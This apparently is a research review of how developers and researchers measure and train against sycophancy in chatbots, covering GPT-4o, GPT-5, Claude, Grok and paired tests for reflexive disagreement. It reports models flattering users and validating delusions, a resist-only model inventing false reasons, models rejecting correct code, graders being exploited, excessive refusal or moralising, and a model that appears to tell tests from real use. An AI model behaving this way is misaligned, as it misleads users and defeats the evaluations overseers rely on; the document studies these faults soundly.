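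The researchers suggest that the model learns sycophancy from the data as a whole. For instance, if the preferred reply in each pair is only slightly more accommodating, a grader may not object to any single reply, but thousands of such pairs still teach the model to accommodate. A stricter rule would not solve this if it were still applied to one reply at a time.

Penalising the model's reliance on an internal direction associated with sycophancy did prevent sycophancy from rising. It also preserved the gains from DPO, which neither Papadatos and Freedman nor Mohsin and colleagues measured for their own penalties. The method needs access to the model's activations and a reliable way to find the direction. Penalising an internal signal might also teach the model to represent sycophancy in a way that a probe can't detect. In this experiment, a probe could still detect sycophancy after training,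 but only after the researchers refitted the probe to the trained model.

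## Developers' measurements on deployed models

Companies that run chatbots can see how a changed reward affects real conversations on a scale that academic experiments cannot match. But they tend to grade the results themselves and to change many parts of training at once, so their figures are better evidence of how a product behaves than of why.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. For such updates, OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

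OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

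OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran evaluations on fixed sets of prompts and A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. The results of both generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation for it in its launch process. The company launched the model because users seemed to like it.

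The A/B tests were a poor way to detect sycophancy. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether it gets them by being useful or by flattering people.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the new signals outweighed an existing restraint, as the added approval signal did in the example of the mediocre poem. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights of the reward signals. It also did not report results for a model trained with all the changes except the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much the ratings mattered. If memory or the newer data caused most of the increase in sycophancy, raising the weight of the primary signal might have been the wrong fix. OpenAI did not say how large the increase was, so the episode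 cannot be used to estimate how much a given change in weight affects sycophancy.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B test results look good.

### GPT-5's sycophancy score

In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI took conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a system prompt is easy to change but affects replies less than further training does.

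OpenAI then measured the result offline, using fixed conversations that could elicit a bad reply, and online, using a random sample of replies to real users in early A/B tests.

| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live traffic, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | Baseline |
| gpt-5-main, which answers quickly | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
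| gpt-5-thinking, which reasons first | 0.040 | — |

The offline score for gpt-5-main is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, close to the drop in live traffic. This is encouraging, because a model that had only learned to handle a fixed set of test conversations would probably have improved less with real users. However, OpenAI published only relative changes for live traffic, not the underlying rates, so a 69% drop could mean a fall from 4% of replies to about 1%, or from 40% to about 12%.

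OpenAI also did not identify the grader, or say whether the same grader both supplied the reward and measured the improvement. If it did, some of the measured drop in sycophancy could be false credit, which Mahmoud and colleagues found when policies learned to exploit a weak grader. OpenAI reported that people who independently checked its factual accuracy grader agreed with it 75% of the time, but it gives no such figure alongside its sycophancy scores.

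The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of other changes in GPT-5. For example, gpt-5-main made factual errors in 26% fewer of its claims than GPT-4o, which could by itself make it less likely to accept a user's mistake. The score for gpt-5-thinking is even harder to interpret because OpenAI gives no sycophancy score for its predecessor, the reasoning model o3. OpenAI disclosed that the sycophancy reward existed, but not its weight or the result of training without it.

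*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, tested chatbots through the interfaces that ordinary users see. ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, and it reinforced delusions and escalated conversations less. This makes it unlikely that the improvement exists only in OpenAI's own scores, although the audit could not isolate which part of GPT-5's training was responsible. The updated models still showed substantial levels of these behaviours.

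The audit also found that conversations with nearly the same average level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. A rate based on randomly sampled replies, like OpenAI's, would miss this. Two products could have the same rate even if one flattered users mildly throughout and the other grew steadily worse in a few long conversations. Published figures may also go out of date quickly, since one model the auditors reached through a developer interface completely reversed its behaviour within two months.

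### Claude, pushback and warmth

Anthropic has tested its Claude models for sycophancy since 2022, before their first public release. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, it described an automated audit in which one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges. Another model grades the transcript, and people spot-check its grades. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions.

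These scores are relative too, so they do not show how often the models were sycophantic. Anthropic also ran the audit itself, using its own model as the auditor, and that model might probe hardest for faults the company already knew about. Outsiders can check part of the result because Anthropic has released a version of the audit tool, Petri, as open source. In November 2025, Anthropic found that its 4.5 models did better on Petri's sycophancy test than every other frontier model it tested.

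The same models did much worse when they had to take over a conversation that had already gone wrong. Anthropic gave them real conversations between users and older Claude models and had them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. Models tend to stay consistent with those replies, which makes it hard to change direction. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5 37%.

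Anthropic thinks these results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found in testing that users could find this excessive. It reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5, and thinks this probably explains that model's lower score. In the automated audit, both models fell within the same 70–85% range. The audit therefore gives little sign that making Opus more pleasant made it more sycophantic, although the harder test suggests that it lost much of its ability to recover from flattery.

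The harder test probably makes the models look worse than they are, because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those in which the earlier model had answered badly. Some may have needed no correction. If only 40% needed it, a perfect model would correct course in 40% of the conversations, and Haiku's 37% would be close to ideal. Anthropic did select for bad answers in a similar test on suicide and self-harm, where Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. Having to continue a bad conversation therefore does not by itself prevent a model from recovering.

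Anthropic published no weights for the training that made Haiku push back, and Haiku differs from Opus in more than that training. The Oxford study *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* provides better evidence for the trade-off because it deliberately trained models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warmer models were about 40% more likely to reinforce users' incorrect beliefs, and the effect was greatest when users expressed sadness. The warmer models did almost as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks and refused harmful requests at similar rates, so general damage from the extra training is unlikely to explain the effect.

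A 40% increase would mean, for example, that a model which had reinforced 20% of false beliefs now reinforced 28%. The increase is substantial, but it comes from training for warmth alone. A developer who also penalised undue agreement might avoid much of it. The result doesn't show whether penalising sycophancy makes a model colder.

### Relationship advice

In 2026 Anthropic measured sycophancy in ordinary use and then trained against it in one area. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April, of which about 38,000 were requests for personal guidance from different users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these conversations, and people checked a small subset of the grades on conversations that users had agreed to share.

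The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationship questions made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations, and Anthropic chose to work on relationship guidance. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. In other conversations, Claude helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

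Anthropic points to pushback as one cause of Claude's higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if these sycophancy rates applied to every topic, the extra pushback would raise the relationship rate by only about half a percentage point. Most of the gap must have another cause, and the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions are a plausible one.

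Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios in which users pushed back in the ways that had led Claude to give in, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution. This grading is a rule component as this report uses the term, but its rule is the constitution's general account of good behaviour, and it has no separate score for flattery.

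To test the new models, Anthropic again had them continue real conversations, this time only ones in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Both Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, also improved on personal guidance in general, although the artificial scenarios covered only relationships.

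In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user sought praise for their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview said it had too little information to judge. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview gave better replies, which declined to tell users what they wanted to hear without simply taking the opposite view.

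The way Anthropic chose the test conversations may exaggerate the improvement. A model's replies vary by chance, so conversations picked because a model failed in them will tend to include replies that were worse than usual for that model. If Opus 4.6 produced some of those failures, the test was biased in favour of its successor. All of the conversations also came from people who had clicked a feedback button, so they may not be typical.

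Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between models and it had no version trained without the data. Training such a version would have been informative, since the data covered a narrow topic and Anthropic already had a test for it. Anthropic still discloses more here than OpenAI does for GPT-5, because it describes the training scenarios, the grading standard and the model that graded the conversations.

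### Grok's personality reward and later penalty

xAI, which develops the Grok models, reported an increase in sycophancy after it had trained against it. In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announced a model with a more engaging personality. The company had used advanced reasoning models as reward models to grade style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, which a program cannot check. In blind comparisons on live traffic, Grok 4.1 won against the previous production model 64.78% of the time.

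xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, includes results on the SycophancyEval test in which a user suggests a wrong answer. In the example, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and hesitantly suggests nitrogen, when the answer is hydrogen. Grok 4 had been sycophantic in 7% of cases. Grok 4.1 was sycophantic in 19% when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it did not.

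In the same document, xAI says that it successfully trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic. That could be true if Grok 4.1 was even more sycophantic before that training, but xAI published no score for that earlier version. The personality reward may have increased agreement more than the other training reduced it. That would resemble OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, including the favourable reaction from users.

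The Decoder also connected the increase with Grok 4.1's greater empathy. xAI illustrated that empathy with a reply to a user who wrote only that they missed their cat so much it hurt. The older model offered sympathy and asked for a favourite memory. Grok 4.1 added, "You gave them a good life, and they knew it." Most people would find this kind, and few would want a grader to reject it, but the user hadn't said how they treated the cat. A reward for empathy can teach a model to make reassuring claims without evidence, and this habit may carry over to questions of fact.

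The explanation remains a guess, because the personality reward was only one of many differences between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. xAI's training also used human feedback and rewards for checkable answers. The company tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, which could also have affected the scores.

For Grok 4.20, released in April 2026, xAI described its penalty more fully. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a language model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and xAI lowers the reward for replies that show it. The company applies the penalty both in situations designed to provoke the behaviour and more generally across other training tasks. It gives no weights and does not publish the judge's instructions. Its results, with those for the earlier models, were:

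| xAI's test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer to follow a user's wrong suggestion | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Replies differ substantially according to the user's stated belief | 36% | — | 35–38% |
| Validates a user's persistent delusion | 4% | 8% | 2% |

(The ranges cover different modes of the same model.)

The penalty may have reduced the first rate, which is now below those of both Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. xAI links the drop in delusion validation to better training against sycophancy. That result came from an automated audit based on Petri, in which one model pressures the target model with scenarios built from handwritten outlines. But the penalty also covered other faults, such as deception, and Grok 4.20 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so these results do not isolate the penalty's effect on sycophancy either.

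The result in the second row hardly changed. For this test, xAI takes a real user's question, such as what the model thinks of UFO sightings, and makes two versions, one adding that aliens are real and the other that they are not. It then counts how often the two replies differ substantially. More than a third of pairs still differed, so a model can learn to resist a wrong guess about chemistry while continuing to adapt its replies to what users believe. This fits what Vennemeyer and colleagues found, that forms of sycophancy can be separate inside a model.

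Some of those differences may be harmless. Good replies might discuss the evidence for alien visits with a believer and unexplained sightings with a sceptic, yet reach the same conclusion. Counting only the pairs in which the conclusion changed would give a clearer measure of undue agreement.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives far lower figures: 0.01% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6. These come from an internal benchmark that measures how often a model drops a correct answer in favour of a user's confident wrong one. The earlier tables use fractions, so the 0.04 for Grok 4.20 means 4%, a hundred times the rate for Grok 4.6. The gap may reflect an easier benchmark as well as better models, because the earlier cards used the public test by Sharma and colleagues. At one to four failures in 10,000, the new benchmark also leaves almost no room to detect further improvement, and it does not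 cover flattery at all.

### System cards from mid-2026

Comparing scores between system cards is risky, even within one company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its safety scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders, datasets and evaluations change over time. Comparisons between companies are riskier still. OpenAI's 0.052 for GPT-5, Anthropic's 9% for personal guidance and xAI's 4% for Grok 4.20 come from different conversations and different definitions of sycophancy, so readers cannot use them to tell which assistant is the least sycophantic.

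OpenAI opens the Astra card with the seven points it considers most important about the launch's safety. They mainly concern cyberattacks, resistance to misuse, and whether the model stays within its authorised limits, and none mentions sycophancy. One finding does bear on the opposite error, since OpenAI's evaluations indicate that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. Training a model to be franker could easily make it more judgmental, so this is useful to measure alongside sycophancy.

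In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives a similarly broad verdict, calling the model its most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit, with particularly high scores for following the constitution. The overall result combines many behaviours, so a model could earn this verdict by cooperating less with misuse while its sycophancy stayed the same.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a problem with the audits, because the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit will underestimate how sycophantic it is with real users. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but the possibility is a good reason to measure sycophancy in live traffic as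 well, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

Sonnet 5's improvement came with a slight increase in what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Haiku 4.5 had a similar problem with pushback. Anthropic did not show that training against sycophancy caused either problem, but one would expect this pattern if a reward penalised undeserved praise more reliably than undeserved criticism. The wet-blanket measure mostly concerns tone. It would count a response that discourages a user with a sound business plan without disputing any facts, but not one that cheerfully tells a user that a correct sum is wrong.

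## Tests for reflexive disagreement

Most sycophancy tests cannot show whether a model has begun to reject correct claims, because the users in them are always wrong. A model can improve its score on such a test by judging claims better or simply by disagreeing more.

### Two rates instead of one

A paired test can distinguish a reduction in sycophancy from reflexive disagreement. The tester takes a question with a known answer and writes two prompts that differ only in the user's stated belief, such as "I think the Danube ends in the Adriatic. Am I right?" and the same prompt with the Black Sea. The share of wrong claims the model agrees with, $a_W$, is the usual sycophancy rate. If the share of right claims it agrees with, $a_R$, falls after training, that is the sign of reflexive disagreement.

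A version of the question with no user opinion shows whether the model knows the answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses all three versions for problems about greatest common divisors. In its training data the user's answer is always correct and the model confirms it, which teaches the model to confirm wrong answers too. Training data in which the user is always wrong could teach the model to disagree even when the user is right.

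Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model against sycophancy, with these results:

| | Agrees when the user is wrong ($a_W$) | Agrees when the user is right ($a_R$) | Correct responses if half of claims are true | Correct responses if 80% are true | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 65% | 80% | 6 |
| Model A | 20% | 90% | 85% | 88% | 36 |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 70% | 64% | 6 |

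The two models would score the same on a test with only mistaken users. But Model B rejects 40 of every 100 correct claims, while Model A rejects 10. If users are right 80% of the time, Model B is worse than the model the developer started with.

The last column shows whether a model has become better at telling true claims from false ones. It divides the odds of agreeing with a right claim by the odds of agreeing with a wrong one:

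$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{a_R/(1-a_R)}{a_W/(1-a_W)}$$

A penalty on all agreement, like the untargeted one in the theory section, multiplies the odds of agreeing with wrong claims and with right ones by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. This happened to Model B, whose odds fell to a sixth of their earlier value in both cases, from 1.5 to 0.25 on wrong claims and from 9 to 1.5 on right ones. Model A's ratio rose because only its agreement with wrong claims fell. The ratio stays exactly the same under such a penalty only if the model starts with one agreement rate for all wrong claims and one for all right claims, so a small change in the ratio across a varied test set means little.

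Tests need a separate category for uncertain replies, which neither agree nor disagree with the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) measured the effect of adding an instruction against sycophancy to prompts that contain a wrong user belief. In several settings, the instruction reduced the rate at which the user's belief turned a correct answer into a wrong one, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao moved from a correct answer to an uncertain one at rates of 21.8% and 20.9%. A test that counted only agreement would miss this loss of correct answers.

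*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labels individual phrases instead of whole replies. It reports that models often mix affirmation with their corrections, which makes the corrections easy to miss. It also reports that models push back less against a false statement from a textbook than against one from a friend. A paired test should therefore attribute the right and wrong claims to the same kind of source.

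### When the user objects to an answer

In conversations with pushback, the corresponding rates are how often a model abandons a correct answer and how often it accepts a correction to a wrong one. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both, calling a change from right to wrong "regressive sycophancy" and a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy". Of 15,345 responses, 14.66% were regressive and 43.52% progressive.

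About three quarters of the changes that SycEval counts as sycophancy brought the model to the right answer. The label makes some sense, since a model that gives in to every objection will reach the right answer whenever the objection is correct. But a developer who trained a model to lower the combined score, which counts changes to both right and wrong answers, could mostly remove changes that corrected a mistake.

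These percentages are shares of all responses, so they do not show how often a model abandoned a correct answer. That depends on how many first answers were correct. If half had been, the models would have accepted 87% of corrections and abandoned 29% of correct answers. At least 43.52% of first answers must have been wrong, so the models abandoned at least 26% of their correct answers.

Yang and colleagues used SycEval to track sycophancy during training. They focused on regressive changes because a progressive change, from a wrong answer to a correct one, is not clearly an error. This is reasonable for measuring sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether a model that abandons fewer correct answers has also stopped accepting corrections.

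Knowing whether an answer is correct is not enough to judge whether a model was reasonable to change it. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence, in which case the model may be updating rationally. An objection given without reasons can also be evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and users pick the correct one 80% of the time, whichever it is. If a model is 60% sure of its answer and a user objects, the chance that the model is right falls to 27% by Bayes' rule, so it should switch. A model that started out 95% sure would still be 83% sure and should keep its answer.

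*Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures both how often models abandon correct answers after an objection and how often they correct wrong ones. It finds that the trade-off between the two depends on how much the model may write before answering. Its results suggest that even an objection with no information in it can help a model correct a mistake, if the model has room to reason again. A rule that rewards models for never changing an answer without new evidence would discourage some of these corrections.

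### Training a model only to resist

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested the effect of training a model only to resist persuasion or only to accept it. They had two small models debate trivia questions, taking turns as the persuader. The persuader argued from logic, emotion or its own credibility. The other model wrote two replies, one when told to resist and one when told to accept. Each reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. When two alternative replies gave different answers, the higher-scoring one became the preferred example.

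Some of these pairs reward keeping a right answer, and others reward accepting a correction. The researchers trained resist-only models on the first kind, accept-only models on the second, and balanced models on an even mix. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO and did three runs for each kind of model.

In half of the test examples, the model's side of the conversation had the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the rest, the positions were reversed.

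| Model and training | Lost a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall accuracy | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 74.7% | 65.6% | 45.4% | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B, resist-only | 35.3% | 22.4% | 43.6% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B, balanced | 47.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 72.9% | 59.2% | 43.2% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist-only | 45.3% | 19.4% | 37.1% | 0.3 |
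| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced | 38.3% | 60.2% | 61.0% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 45.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist-only | 49.3% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 19.6% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 9.0 |

(The odds ratios come from the average rates and treat every lost correct answer as agreement. The two halves of the test do not use matched questions, so the ratios are useful only for comparing versions of the same model.)

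Resist-only training made all three models much less likely to accept corrections and lowered their odds ratios, while balanced training raised them. The 70-billion-parameter model did not get better at keeping correct answers under resist-only training, although its results varied widely between runs. The resist-only models had learned to reject what the other speaker said, mostly regardless of whether it was true.

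A test of resistance alone would have reversed the ranking, placing the resist-only model above the balanced one. When an adversary argued for misinformation, the original 70B model adopted it 60.8% of the time, the balanced model 22.7% and the resist-only model 15.1%. Another test measured accuracy before and after the challenge "Are you sure?" The original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the resist-only model's barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%. The resist-only model's accuracy was already low because in some runs it had learned to refuse to answer. The balanced model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

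In one sample conversation, a model claims that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and the other speaker correctly adds Martin Peters. Training the resist-only model to hold its position had also taught it to invent reasons, and it replies that Peters's goal was an own goal by a German player.

The balanced model relied heavily on its own knowledge. The researchers could predict with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch answers from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. This reliance works for trivia the model half remembers. It would help less when a user knows something the model finds implausible, such as a recent change in the law.

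*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) found a similar trade-off with written evidence. The study tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The user insisted on a wrong answer when a model answered correctly, and a model that answered wrongly received a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim.

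They then used DPO to teach the models to keep correct answers under pressure. Three of the models gave in less often on all four datasets, but in nine of those twelve cases they also became worse at accepting at least one of the two forms of evidence. Some of these losses were only a point or two. The largest were on a fact-checking dataset, where Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 points less often but also accepted evidence 48.9 to 53.7 points less often, depending on its form. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, gave in more often on every dataset after the training.

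The training could also make a model less likely to accept evidence from users in particular. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance of worked solutions fell by 18.3 points when the text was presented as a reference note and by 53.2 points when the same text was presented as the user's opinion. Before training, all four models already accepted evidence less readily when it came from the user.

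Training on both skills at once helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the skills still did not improve together. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because giving in and accepting evidence rely on many of the same components inside the models.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows that testing only one stance can make a faulty correction look successful. The experiment added a direction to Llama-3-8B's activations to reduce sycophancy, and a single-stance test indicated that it worked. Testing both stances showed that the model also agreed less with factually correct statements, though the effect on sycophantic agreement was much larger. The model represented the two kinds of agreement separately, as Vennemeyer and colleagues also found, but the correction affected both, so separate representations do not guarantee that a developer can change one without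 the other.

The simplest way to keep a model from learning to always disagree is to balance the training data. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) turns each trivia question into two prompts, one from a user who believes the right answer and one from a user who believes a wrong one. The preferred reply agrees with the first user and corrects the second. A control model trains on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled, which would show whether a change comes from the preferences or from extra training.

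### Overcompensation in a bet

Some deployed models may favour other people over the user. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, asked four models to decide bets between a user and the user's friend, so that siding wrongly with the user would cost the friend. They used 100 factual questions, swapped who held the right answer and who spoke first, and ran each prompt 50 times. Averaged over the two speaking orders, the models sided with the user at these rates:

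| Model | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 3% |
| Mistral Large | 85% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94% | 18% |

An unbiased judge would side with the user in half of the bets. Claude did so in about 43% and Mistral in 45%, a pattern that Ben Natan and Tsur call "anti-sycophancy". They suggest that these models overcompensate when agreement would harm someone else, perhaps because annotators rewarded fairness, but they did not test this explanation.

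The result looks less alarming when the two error rates are considered separately. Claude wrongly ruled against the user in 17% of the bets the user should have won, hardly more than GPT-4o's 15%. The models differed mainly in the bets the user should have lost, where Claude almost never sided with the user. Claude's mistakes favoured the friend, but it judged these bets more accurately than GPT-4o.

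Outside the bet, when a user simply asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" and the friend had nothing at stake, neither Claude nor Mistral overcompensated either. All four models favoured whichever answer came last, so a paired test also has to vary the order. The reported significance levels probably overstate the certainty, because 50 repetitions of a prompt at the least random setting provide much less information than 50 different questions. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

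### Warm and cold models

If training models to be warm makes them sycophantic, training them to be cold might make them disagree too much. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested both kinds of training. The researchers rewrote the assistant's replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. They also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations.

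Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points even when the user expressed no opinion to agree with, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. When the user expressed only sadness, the increase was 11.9 points. Models trained to be cold had error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than the originals', so a colder style did not generally make them less accurate.

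The main results leave out prompts in which the user states a correct belief. A warm model that agreed with everybody would do well on those prompts, while a cold model might do worse than the model it was trained from. The experiment is good evidence about the drawbacks of warmth, but it cannot rule out reflexive disagreement in the cold models.

### Criticism without an answer key

For feedback on a poem or advice about a quarrel, a tester has no correct answer to give the user. Sometimes a tester can create one by planting a fault. For example, the tester could show the model students' proofs, each in a sound version and a version with a broken step, and count how often the model objects to each version. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports a similar test on correct and faulty programs. It found that models often reject correct code, and that many of these rejections come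 with confident explanations that add unstated requirements or speculate about failures.

The work does not attribute this to training against sycophancy, so a developer would need to compare the same model before and after such training to test whether it is the cause. A prompt that invites criticism of style can also lead a model to reject code that works.

Researchers often test a model's personal advice by comparing it with other people's judgements. An early version of ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, found that eight models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 42% of cases where a Reddit crowd considered it inappropriate. A test for excessive criticism would count how often a model blames the writer when the crowd sided with them. ELEPHANT's later test presents each quarrel from both sides, so a tester could also count the quarrels where the model blames the speaker both times.

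Crowd judgements are a weaker standard than known correct answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a gap between models and people may reflect a broader difference in moral judgement instead of sycophancy. Likewise, a model that blames more people than Reddit users do may just have stricter standards. Comparing replies to the same story with and without the user's own opinion would help separate differences in moral judgement from reactions to that opinion.

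Researchers have also done little to check whether users notice the faults that the tests measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found that it did not evaluate human perception. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has since begun to do so by having 877 people read conversations and rate the chatbot. The resulting scale covers uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Both human raters and language models gave higher scores to models instructed to be highly sycophantic than to models instructed to avoid sycophancy.

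Such a scale measures whether a reply seems sycophantic, not whether its criticism was fair. Scores also rose with perceived empathy, so the scale could reward coldness, as ELEPHANT's validation score does. People liked the excitement but disliked the obsequiousness, which suggests that a rule should not treat all enthusiasm as flattery.

Language models can apply a scale consistently without agreeing with people. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), four models graded replies on six questions about sycophancy. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to the six questions rise and fall together, was above 0.99. A grader that labeled all kind remarks sycophantic could still score 0.99. The graders easily separated neutral or mildly validating replies from ones written to be sycophantic, but telling fair criticism from slightly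 excessive criticism is harder. Agreement with people on individual replies can be much lower, as it was for the PersistBench grader.

### Is overcorrection rare or seldom measured?

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of a written rule in the reward:

| Experiment | Training or intervention | Tests agreement with correct claims or acceptance of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Fanous and colleagues | Deployed models, no comparison of training methods | Yes |
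| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Fine-tuning and DPO with an answer key | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | DPO, fine-tuning and steering | Yes |
| *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* | Steering | Yes |
| Ben Natan and Tsur | Deployed models, no comparison of training methods | Yes |
| *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* | Fine-tuning for warmth or coldness | No, in the main results |

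Some deployed models in these tests may have been trained partly with rules, but nobody can tell what effect the rules had without comparing those models to versions trained without them. Mohsin and colleagues come closest to testing this, because the evidence supports the user in half of their prompts, but their agreement penalty is not a written rule.

This gap may mean that overcorrection is rare under a composite reward. Resist-only training never shows a model a case where it should give way, but ordinary preference data includes many users who are right and rewards agreeing with them, which should offset some of a rule's pressure to disagree. Llama-3.1 did not contradict correct users more often after training with Mohsin and colleagues' reward, although their measure would have missed evasive replies. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) claims that its post-training method made models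 more robust on scientific questions without making them less adaptable. Anthropic reported only a slight increase in wet-blanket responses.

Reports of overcorrection may instead be scarce because few people have looked for it. *Room to Reconsider* observes that earlier studies of pushback mostly counted how often models abandoned correct answers, and OpenAI published GPT-5's sycophancy scores without reporting how often the model disagreed with users who were right. When researchers trained models only to resist pushback and measured both kinds of error, overcorrection was common and sometimes severe. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that overcorrection is rare. The size of the problem under a written rule is still unknown, because those experiments removed the pressure towards agreement that a preference reward supplies.

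Closing the gap would not take a large test. With independent samples, testing each version of a model on about 700 correct claims would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in $a_R$ from 90% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same claims before and after training would usually require fewer.
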